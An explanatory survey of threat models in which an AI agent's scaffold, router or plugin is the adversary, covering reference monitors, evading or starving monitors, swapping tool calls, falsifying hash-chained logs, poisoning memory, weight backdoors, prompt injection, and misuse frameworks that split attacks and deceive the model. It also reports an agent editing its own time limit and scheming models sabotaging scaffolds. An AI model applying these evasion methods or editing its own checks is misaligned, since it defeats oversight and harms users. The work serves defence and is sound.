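# Threat models in which an AI agent's scaffold, not its model, is the adversary

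## What is a scaffold, and what changes if it is the adversary?

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets the model act on a computer. The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the scaffold, assembles the text the model reads, runs the commands the model outputs, and keeps the record of what happened. Many vendors and researchers call it a "harness". *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 40 coding scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and describes their job as assembling context, mediating tool use and authorising actions.

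Safety and security research on agents has mostly focused on the risk that the model might obey malicious text on a web page or have goals of its own. In both cases, defenders tend to put their checks in the scaffold. But a threat model (a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker controls) can also treat the scaffold as the adversary. The model then behaves as its developer intended, and the attacker controls the scaffold or something attached to it, such as a plugin or a router that relays traffic between the scaffold and the company running the model.

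### One coding task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine, handles a small request. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The scaffold puts this request after general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current directory, and a list of tools. The tools include a shell for running commands, a planner, web search, and whatever the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that links agents to outside tools and data. The scaffold then sends all of this to the inference server, the machine that runs the model.

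The model's first reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to print the README using the shell tool. Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet, because the model has only produced text. The scaffold has to parse that text, run the command, append the output to the bundle and send everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, and the user reads that the diagram is in place.

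Bolin mentions that Codex sends the full history with every request rather than relying on the server to store it. This is important for security because the model's only information about the job is what the latest request contains, so the scaffold supplies the record of earlier steps as well as the current input. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter substitute. The server sets the order of the opening items and controls the system message, which has the highest priority in the prompt, but the tool list and the instructions come from the user's side.

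Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* divides this work among three machines. The inference server answers requests for text. The scaffold server keeps the agent's state, queries the inference server, parses the answers and sends out the resulting actions. The execution server runs the agent's commands. On a laptop, the scaffold and the commands often share one computer, as in the README job, while in a large deployment one scaffold service might direct many execution machines. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service with a similar design. Anthropic first ran everything in a single container, then separated the harness, the sandbox where code runs, and the session log. The harness now calls the sandbox as a function, passing it a name and an input and getting back a string.

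In the basic loop, the model and the execution server communicate only through the scaffold, which can alter any request or result. Anthropic's engineers built in this ability for a benign purpose, to let the scaffold reorganise stored events before the model sees them.

### The assumption of an honest scaffold

AI control is research on keeping AI use safe even if the model is trying to cause harm. The talk *AI Control*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a model controlled if "we'll probably be okay even if this model is scheming against us". Scheming means covertly working against one's overseers. The usual setup assumes the model may be hostile and relies on trusted code to query it, pass its proposed actions to a monitor and act on the monitor's verdict.

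Researchers who defend agents against outside attackers often state that they trust the scaffold. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, assume that the user installed the scaffold from a trusted vendor, that no attacker has modified it and that it operates as intended. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) lists the scaffolding among its trusted parts, along with the system prompt and the tool implementations. In *SafeHarness* (2026), the adversary may compromise any external channel but cannot directly change the model's weights or the harness code. These assumptions are sensible for testing whether, for example, a poisoned web page can hijack an agent, because such a test has to hold something fixed. But a reader can go wrong by applying the results to a setting where the scaffold can't be trusted.

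*SafeHarness* also writes the loop in symbols. At step $k$ the scaffold presents a context $c_k$ to the model $M$ and receives a response $r_k = M(c_k)$. If $r_k$ contains a call to some tool $t_i$ with arguments $a_k$, the scaffold executes the call and adds the observation to the next context, $c_{k+1}$. If the scaffold is honest, $c_k$ faithfully represents what the user and the environment provided, the call that runs is the call in $r_k$, and the observation in $c_{k+1}$ is what the execution server returned.

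A hostile scaffold can break any one of them and leave the others alone. In the README job, the model might work in good faith on a task that the user never set. Or the model might ask to print the file, and the scaffold might run a different command. The scaffold could also hide that substitution by returning an ordinary README, so that the model carries on drawing its diagram.

Many assurances about agents depend on these matches. Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects the user only if the model sees the real request and its answer determines what happens next. An approval prompt protects the user only if it shows the command that will run, and the scaffold usually displays the prompt. An audit depends on the transcript, which the scaffold usually writes. Anthropic keeps its session log outside the harness and lets the harness only add to it, so the record survives a crash.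 The harness still writes the entries, though, and an append-only log preserves false entries too.

Some protections still work when the harness is hostile. In Anthropic's design, the harness never handles the user's login credentials, because a separate proxy fetches them from a vault and makes the outside call itself. A hostile harness could still use the proxy to do damage in the user's name, but it could not copy the credentials, because it does not control the machine that handles them.

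### The trusted base and the reference monitor

In security engineering, the trusted computing base, or trusted base, is the set of parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on these parts, so it can fail if any of them fails. The guarantee holds even if parts outside the base are malicious.

Designers of agent defences differ widely on which components they trust. Joos and Pradel trust the scaffold. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, trust the host computer, an isolation layer and the monitor, but no part of the agent, including its model, tools and memory. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also treats the agent's code and setup as untrusted. Its trusted base consists of a compiler for the programming language Scala, a library that controls what the agent's programs may do, the runtime that executes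 programs once the compiler has checked them, and optionally a local model for handling classified material.

The standard account of what a monitor needs comes from a study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and so had to plan for a malicious user with permission to run programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

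- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's comment on the second requirement applies most directly to scaffolds. If a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, whose hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But to read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Everyone therefore had to trust GCOS III, which together with its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

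Much like GCOS III, a scaffold acts on someone else's behalf, and the checks depend on its cooperation. AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's monitor, shows how far this dependence can go even in a careful design. It intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, before they take effect. A language model then judges whether each doubtful call is necessary and safe for the task. In Joos and Pradel's tests on 340 attacks, including prompt injections and malicious tools, AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%.

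All of those trials had an honest scaffold, and AgentBouncer needs one. In Joos and Pradel's pseudocode, the agent's own run starts the monitor, passes it each upcoming tool call and the model's reason for it, and shuts it down at the end. A hostile scaffold could simply never start the monitor, which would violate the second requirement, that the system always invoke it. A subtler scaffold could start the monitor but give it a false task and a false reason, so that reading a password file looks like a necessary step.

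The first requirement, that the monitor be protected from tampering, also fails if the scaffold is the adversary. Joos and Pradel run the untrusted tools in a separate container, which protects the monitor from the tools but not from the scaffold, because their assumptions don't require protection from the scaffold.

Simpler monitors are even more exposed. If the scaffold is meant to consult a second language model before each action, it controls whether to ask, what to show that model, and whether to follow the answer. Even a flawless monitor would fail here, because the attacker doesn't need to fool it. Hempel and colleagues similarly note that when a defence sits inside an agent's framework and can observe only the declared tools, complete coverage is "an assumption about the deployment" rather than a property of the mechanism.

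Rescuing the arrangement by adding the scaffold to the trusted base would mean verifying the scaffold, as Anderson's rule demands, and the third requirement makes this hard. Coding scaffolds are large products that change often and load third-party parts, and 13 of the 40 that Zhu and colleagues catalogued are closed-source. Anderson similarly warned that when the manufacturer maintains the software, the customer has no way to guarantee that nobody has inserted a trap door, a hidden means of switching off the controls.

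*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) contains a compact statement of what a monitor's approval is worth. Let $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ be the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as requested by action $a$, and let $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a)$ be the effects that actually follow when $a$ runs in system state $S$. The approval bounds the harm only if

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a).$$

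A changed harness or tool can break the relation between requested and actual effects by doing more than the call suggests. In the README job, the call might be to read one file, but the changed harness or tool might also send a private key to a stranger.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a reference monitor has to sit outside the model, but that this alone is not enough because the monitor must check every path from the agent to an effect. By the same reasoning, moving the monitor outside the scaffold is necessary but not sufficient. Hempel and colleagues get further than most with Kairos. Given a sound host and isolation layer, no effect leaves its isolated environment without passing the monitor, even if the agent is fully adversarial. Their method for deciding which effects to release is weaker, since it assumes that the agent does not disguise where its data came from. They also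 treat the connection to the model provider as internal and assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. A hostile router would sit on that connection, which is one reason to treat the choice of monitor position separately.

### Three causes of the same harmful command

Suppose an investigator finds that a coding agent downloaded and ran a stranger's code. The local record shows one shell command. A backdoor in the model's weights, a prompt injection, or a hostile scaffold could have produced it, and people regularly confuse the three.

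A weight backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model through training that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. In their more effective design, the poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger calls for a command that fetches and runs a script from an attacker's server. The researchers then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might easily include. With this trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. This measure favours the attacker because one success in 32 attempts is enough. On a standard set of ordinary command-line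 requests, the poisoned models produced the command in 0.0% of samples. The attacker had no access to the scaffold, but an honest scaffold would run the command when the model produced it.

In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't tamper with the model's weights but writes something that the agent will read. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, had set up Claude Code to sort the issues filed against their project. The prompt included each issue's title, and anyone could file an issue. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) relays Adnan Khan's account of how a title disguised as an error message could get the model to install a package of the attacker's choosing. Here too, the model issues the command. It is following instructions in the title, and the scaffold runs the command because its owners had configured it to allow shell commands.

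If the software around the model is hostile, the agent can run a harmful command that the model never issued. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, assume an honest provider and a malicious router between it and the coding agent. When the model proposes an ordinary command or software package, the router substitutes the attacker's and can leave the surrounding explanation unchanged. The agent then downloads and runs the attacker's code while the text describes routine work. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent executes the tampered call and cannot tell from outside whether the router returned the provider's exact response. A compromised scaffold can make the same substitution one step later, after a genuine response has arrived.

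Matsuoka (2026) warns in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that such mechanisms can leave the same trace of tool calls but require different forensic evidence and different repairs. The most useful evidence would be the provider's copy of the response, if the provider kept one. If the harmful command is missing from that copy, something between the model and the shell added it, and retraining the model would not help. If the command is present, the investigator has to look at what the model read. An explicit instruction in an issue title points to injection. If the model read a harmless file path and no instruction, the evidence points to the weights, and replacing the scaffold would not prevent the next harmful command from running.

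The test can miss a hostile scaffold that works through the model. Matsuoka's "harness-level implant" covers skills (packages of instructions and scripts for an agent), tool descriptions and configuration files that carry hidden instructions. The model reads them and issues the command itself, so the provider's copy looks like an ordinary injection, showing the planted text but not who planted it. A hostile scaffold has more control than an outside attacker, who usually controls one document among many and depends on the model obeying it. The scaffold writes the entire input, can put the text back after someone deletes it, and can still change the output if the model refuses.

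## How does a scaffold become hostile?

A scaffold can become hostile to its user or to other people in six ways. An attacker can tamper with the software before the user installs it. A company that relays the agent's traffic can cheat. An employee can change the prompt or the code, and a faulty update can accidentally do similar damage. An AI model can write or edit the scaffold's code. Finally, a customer can build a scaffold to misuse an honest model. In each case, the adversary controls something different and the defender can rely on different people.

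### Supply-chain attackers

A supply-chain attacker gets hostile code into software the user chooses to install. This might be the whole scaffold, a library inside it, or an extension such as a plugin or tool server. The user, the model and the model provider are all honest. The vendor usually is too, though the attacker may have compromised it first.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a crude example of a hostile scaffold. Criminals set up websites offering cheap access to several AI models. Visitors downloaded what looked like popular agent software, including Claude Code, but the programs collected the logins on their machines and sent them to the criminals. Resetting a stolen account helped only briefly, because the program was still running and collected the new login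 too.

In that scheme the attacker supplied the entire program. Someone who runs only a tool server controls less, but keeps that control after installation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage computing clusters, assumes that a malicious server can change its tool descriptions or responses at any time. The version a user inspected at installation may therefore no longer be the one running.

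Agent software attracts thieves because it holds valuable credentials. Someone who steals a key to an AI service can resell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, causing it to reveal the keys the vendor used to access several model providers. The same criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

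### Dishonest intermediaries

An attacker doesn't have to break in if the user chooses to send traffic through a hostile router or reseller, often to save money. Fu and colleagues studied a router that replaces commands in the model's replies, and Anthropic found a reseller that substituted a different model.

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different AI model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. The group was therefore both a dishonest intermediary and a supply-chain attacker.

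In this case, the customers and Anthropic were honest, but Claude's honesty didn't protect the customers because Claude never received their requests. An investigator who asked Anthropic for its copy of a suspicious response would have found that none existed. Anthropic could see the stolen accounts in use, but that activity would appear under the victims' names. A customer might notice that the answers were worse than expected, but that would be poor evidence of fraud.

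### Insiders

An insider already has permission to work on the scaffold. The easiest part to change is often the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation. Changing it takes no programming or retraining, and the new text can affect every conversation at once.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI attributed this to "an unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and promised to publish its prompts, add checks and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

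The statement didn't name the person, reproduce the altered text or explain how the change got past review. Grok also generated a post blaming "some rogue employee", but this adds no evidence, since a chatbot's account of its operator's internal affairs is only generated text. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI co-founder had also blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change after an earlier episode, in February 2025.

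If xAI's account is right, the model followed its instructions, and the users and everyone at the company except one employee were honest. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so out of place. A change that slightly slanted answers to political questions could have lasted much longer.

Publishing prompts can help outsiders catch subtler changes, but few companies do it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published prompts and had committed to logging its changes to them, but those updates did not apply to its API, the service through which other companies' software calls the model. The published prompts also omitted the descriptions of the model's tools.

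### Faults with no adversary

Grok failed again two months later, on 8 July 2025, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI traced the problem to an update it had made the previous night to code upstream of the bot. For 16 hours, the update added old instructions to what the model read.

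xAI found the responsible lines through ablations, meaning that its engineers took out parts of the instructions and watched how the behaviour changed. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok followed these lines by producing more of it, where it should have refused.

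xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also quotes. Elon Musk, who owns the company, gave two other explanations in the same week. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts the blame on manipulation by users. On 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk reported having spent hours on the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". So within days, xAI and its owner had blamed the input, the scaffold and the model.

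The ablations support the claim that the old instructions set off the behaviour. They don't show that the model was irrelevant, because another model might have responded to the same instructions by making rude jokes without praising Hitler. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also openly told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek concluded that both the training and the instructions probably played a part. This seems more plausible than xAI's account, in which the model played no part.

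Publishing the prompts didn't expose the fault, because the public copy on 8 July differed from the prompt the model was using. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and could not find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

In both May and July, the model received instructions that xAI says it didn't intend. Only the company's internal records could show that one change was deliberate and the other an accident. The difference matters for defence because an insider, unlike a fault, may try to hide or adapt when someone investigates. Simply comparing the intended prompt with the one actually sent would probably catch a fault, but an insider might falsify the comparison.

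Faults can also do damage through actions. Narasimha lists "benign failure" among the threats to agents that manage clusters, such as an automatic repair that restarts a service over and over. Narasimha proposes enforcing limits outside the agent, so that they hold whatever the cause. The paper presents a design but no measurements of how well it works.

### AI-written scaffolds

AI models now write much of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn.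 Engineers approve that code before Google uses it.

Claude has written most of the code of its own scaffold, Claude Code. Anthropic estimates that AI generated about 90% of it, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reports.

Such percentages depend heavily on what people count. Fortune (2026) carried claims of 100%, but these came from individuals at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier put the figure at 90%, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company average was nearer 50%. A share of lines also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic has since published a figure that comes closer to measuring this, which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads'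 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

These figures show how much opportunity a scheming model would have to sabotage a scaffold, but they aren't evidence that any model has done so. An honest model's mistake counts as a fault, though a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a bad line of code was a mistake or deliberate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review has become the limit on Anthropic's output as Claude writes more of the code. A company in that position can let code wait for a reviewer or let reviewers spend less time on each change, and the second choice would help a dishonest model.

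How directly a model can reach its own scaffold depends on how the machines are set up. Redwood Research points out that when the scaffold runs on its own server, the model can normally change the scaffold's code only by submitting an edit that the company then deploys, which gives people a chance to stop it. A model might avoid that step by writing a second, unauthorised scaffold that lacks the first one's safety checks, on the machine where it runs commands. If the new scaffold sent its requests to the company's inference server, fairly basic monitoring there should catch blatant cases.

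When an agent's commands run on the same machine as its scaffold, the agent may be able to edit the scaffold directly. The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, edited its own code to extend its time limit. Sakana had let it run code on the machine that held its scaffold, a choice that Redwood Research calls "bizarre". The agent also once started too many processes, and another time filled the disk and crashed the computer. The time limit was in the agent's way and the agent was able to change it, but nothing in these incidents suggests a hidden goal.

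The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a research system, was designed to have a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own scaffold while the underlying model stayed fixed. The system tested the new versions on programming problems to help choose which to build on. Any such process is risky because the test scores may not reflect everything the designers care about. An edit that removes a safety check could survive if it raises the score or leaves it unchanged.

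One model may write a scaffold that a different model later runs inside. A company could replace a dishonest model with an honest one but keep the scaffold the old model wrote. Testing the new model would not reveal a problem in that scaffold.

### Customers who build scaffolds for misuse

In the remaining case, the scaffold's owner is the adversary and the victims are other people. The scaffold does exactly what its owner wants. The provider and the model are both honest, so the owner has to deceive or persuade the model.

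Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

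The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the framework gave separate instances of Claude small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The framework kept track of the attack and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

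Anthropic says each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". A security tester and a spy both scan networks, but only the tester has the owner's permission. The framework could leave out whether the owner had agreed. The operators also lied about it, telling Claude that they worked for genuine cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

It is hard to tell how much the splitting contributed and how much the cover story did. Anthropic writes that the framework used Claude to break the attacks into smaller jobs. An instance doing this presumably saw more of the plan than the instances that carried out the jobs, so the cover story probably mattered most there. Claude's unreliability also hindered the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

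Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long. Anthropic could see many requests from the same accounts, while each instance of Claude had access only to its own job.

Later evidence suggests that the method has spread. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100, although it used only 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). Guru and colleagues conclude that the group's scaffold set it apart by linking the techniques into a single operation.

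That conclusion rests mainly on one case. They used the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which has no category for automated orchestration, so they could not count it across the 832 accounts as they counted techniques. They predict that scaffolding will distinguish the most dangerous actors, but in the year they studied, the best marker was whether an actor used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network.

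By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Public tools such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the scaffolding. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had a lead agent assign work to many other agents and saved the state of its campaigns between sessions. Anthropic warns that its published cases are not typical misuse, and several of the most serious break-ins had a human directing every step.

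The same approach works outside hacking. Anthropic reports that a French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A single request to rewrite an article looks like ordinary editing, and the deception becomes visible only when someone sees the articles together or finds the sites.

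Attackers can also make it harder for a provider to detect misuse from the requests it receives. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' rightful owners. If an attacker split the work among several providers, each might see too little of it to recognise the pattern.

In the table below, the user is the person who gives the agent its task.

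| Origin | Is the model honest? | Is the provider honest? | Is the user honest? | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | The vendor, or a user who checks what is installed and running |
| Dishonest intermediary | Yes, but requests may go to a different model | Yes | Yes | A user who can compare responses with the provider's records |
| Insider | Yes | Yes, except for the insider if the provider also runs the scaffold | Yes | Colleagues who review changes; users, if the effect is obvious |
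| Fault with no adversary | Yes | Yes | Yes | The operator's engineers; users, if the effect is obvious |
| AI that writes or edits the scaffold | The model that wrote the code may not be; the model running in it may be | Yes | Yes | Code reviewers, if the edit goes through review |
| Customer who builds for misuse | Yes, but deceived | Yes | No | The provider, if it can connect the requests; the victims |

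## What can a hostile scaffold do?

A scaffold handles five things that matter for security: the model's input, its output, any memory the agent keeps between sessions, the record a monitor reads, and the screen where a person approves actions. An attacker with control of the whole scaffold controls all five, while one with control of only a plugin or router usually controls one or two. Most experiments have tested these weaker attackers, so the results probably understate what a fully hostile scaffold could do.

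### The model's input

An attacker who controls the input can misrepresent the user's task to the model. The scaffold can replace the user's request, leave out a restriction such as "don't touch the live database", or add a false claim that the user has already agreed to something. It can also falsify the results of the model's actions. If the tests fail and the scaffold reports that they passed, an honest model will tell the user that the work is finished.

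A malicious plugin can do some of what a hostile scaffold can. Many scaffolds let plugins register hooks, which are commands that the scaffold runs at set moments, such as the start of a session or the end of a tool call. These commands run without the model calling them and may never appear in its context. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious hooks on seven scaffolds. Hooks that tampered with a tool's output before the model read it succeeded in an average of 71% of runs across the seven.

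Users can do little to check what the model read. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to the official services and through 20 relays that resell access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for) than the official service did. Those relays may have added hidden text to the requests or merely inflated the count, and the researchers couldn't tell which from outside.

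### The model's output

Fu and colleagues, who studied routers that swap commands in a model's replies, write a response as

$$r = \langle r^{\text{txt}}, r^{\text{act}} \rangle.$$

The text part of a response $r$, written $r^{\text{txt}}$, is the explanation a developer reads. The action part, $r^{\text{act}}$, holds the tool calls, including their arguments and order. An intermediary receives $r$ and delivers a possibly altered response, $\tilde{r}$. The agent then carries out $\tilde{r}^{\text{act}}$, even if it differs from $r^{\text{act}}$. An attacker can therefore leave the explanation unchanged and change only what the computer does.

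Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, followed one small repair to Django, a framework for building websites, through a malicious relay. The provider's edit contained a line that makes strangers' text safe to display on a page. The relay changed that line so that the text would go onto the page unchecked. Claude Code wrote the altered edit into the project, the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The tests checked whether the feature worked, not whether it was secure. Anyone able to post text on a site running the altered code could plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers.

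This step leaves three records: what the provider produced, what the agent received and what ran. The last two match because the agent did exactly what it received. The first differs, but a developer normally doesn't have it. A careful reviewer could still catch the bad line by reading the code, although the unchanged comment beside it made the edit look deliberate.

Luo and colleagues got the same outcome with all five models they tried. They also ran the attack on a large set of programming exercises. Among the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the planted weakness, compared with none of the unaltered ones.

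### The SIDEL experiments

Fu and colleagues built SIDEL, a framework that collects the same three records automatically. It places a router that the researchers control between a coding agent and the provider. For each turn $t$, it stores the provider's response $r_t$, the delivered response $\tilde{r}_t$, and the delivered response's effect on the project, $e_t$.

A model may answer the same request differently each time, and this variation could hide the effect of an attack or be mistaken for one. SIDEL therefore records an ordinary run, then replays the recorded responses to the agent, altering one at a randomly chosen turn. It compares this with an unaltered replay, so the alteration should explain most of any difference.

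The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data, and tampering with outside software a project depends on. They planted each call in three real repair tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for every setup. They tested the agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The four levels of alteration were replacing the response, appending an action to it, inserting an action and rewriting the explanation to match, and regenerating the whole response around the action.

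In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. It planned the work and read the relevant files. On the fourth turn, it received a command to download and run a stranger's script. The command was unrelated to the warning, but it ran without triggering a review.

The main measure is the defence success rate, the share of planted calls that the defences blocked before execution. For the two added mitigations, the researchers also counted how many of the blocked calls were legitimate.

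| Setup | Planted calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that were legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents with automatic approval, at all four levels | 0% | – |
| Ten permission settings across the four agents | 0% | – |
| Claude Code with four different models, response replaced | 0% | – |
| Claude Code with a list of permitted web domains and packages | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Claude Code with a separate model reviewing calls | 39.1–64.4% | 9.0–53.2% |

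The first result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers had set the agents to run everything without asking for approval, as many developers do. There was therefore little to stop the planted call from running on the computer.

The results for permission settings are more informative, because some of those settings are meant to restrict the agent. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read files but not change anything. According to Fu and colleagues, that restriction is an instruction to the model in the prompt, so it has no effect on a call that the router adds after the model has replied. Other settings use an automatic reviewer, but the review requests went through the same malicious router. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the 0% doesn't show that a person would have missed the planted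 calls.

The choice of model didn't affect whether the planted call ran, but it did affect how well the agent did the rest of the job. Task success fell by 0.91 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average. A user who judged the agent by its finished work would have had little reason to suspect anything.

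Both added mitigations helped, but they also blocked legitimate calls. The list of permitted domains and packages can only catch attacks that involve an unlisted one, and between 30% and 44% of the calls it blocked were legitimate. The reviewing models did better when the router replaced the response, where three of the four blocked more than 60% of planted calls. At the subtlest level, the best reviewer blocked 50.8%. When Kimi-2.7 Code was the reviewer, more than half of the calls it blocked at the two subtlest levels were legitimate. File edits never triggered a review, so the reviewers could not catch the 49 of 400 planted calls (about 12%) that were file edits.

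The reviewers also had an advantage they would lose under a hostile scaffold. The researchers connected them directly to their providers, bypassing the router, and an honest scaffold enforced the reviewers' verdicts.

The percentages come from handwritten attacks and only three tasks, with one run for each combination of task and attack. Different attacks could easily change the figures for the two mitigations. The zeros are probably more robust, because the agents' design gave them no way to check that a call came from the model.

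### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences and summaries of past work. False notes can do harm long after the attack. If a hostile scaffold falsely records that the user always wants a certain package installed, an honest model might install it a month later, even under a clean scaffold that reads the same notes.

A single malicious tool can often tamper with memory too. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that agents often store their memory, reference documents and login credentials as files on the user's device. An installed tool runs with the agent's access to those files, so it can read, change or delete them. The tool normally can't see the user's request or the session history unless the agent passes them to it. The scaffold has both, so it could write false memories that fit the conversation and are harder to spot.

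How easily an attacker can make lasting changes depends on the product. Li and colleagues tested hooks designed to become permanent through the scaffold's configuration. These succeeded in every run on OpenCode and WorkBuddy, in 6% of runs on Claude Code, and in none on Codex CLI. The researchers attribute the failures to file and network restrictions and to isolating the agent's commands.

### The record given to a monitor

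A monitor that reads the transcript depends on whoever wrote it to record events accurately. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Records can be misleading even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, rejects a reply if the model makes several tool calls at once, and then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made, though each record looked complete.

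A hostile scaffold can falsify a log even when the log is sealed with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one so that later edits show up. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check all 28 times because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

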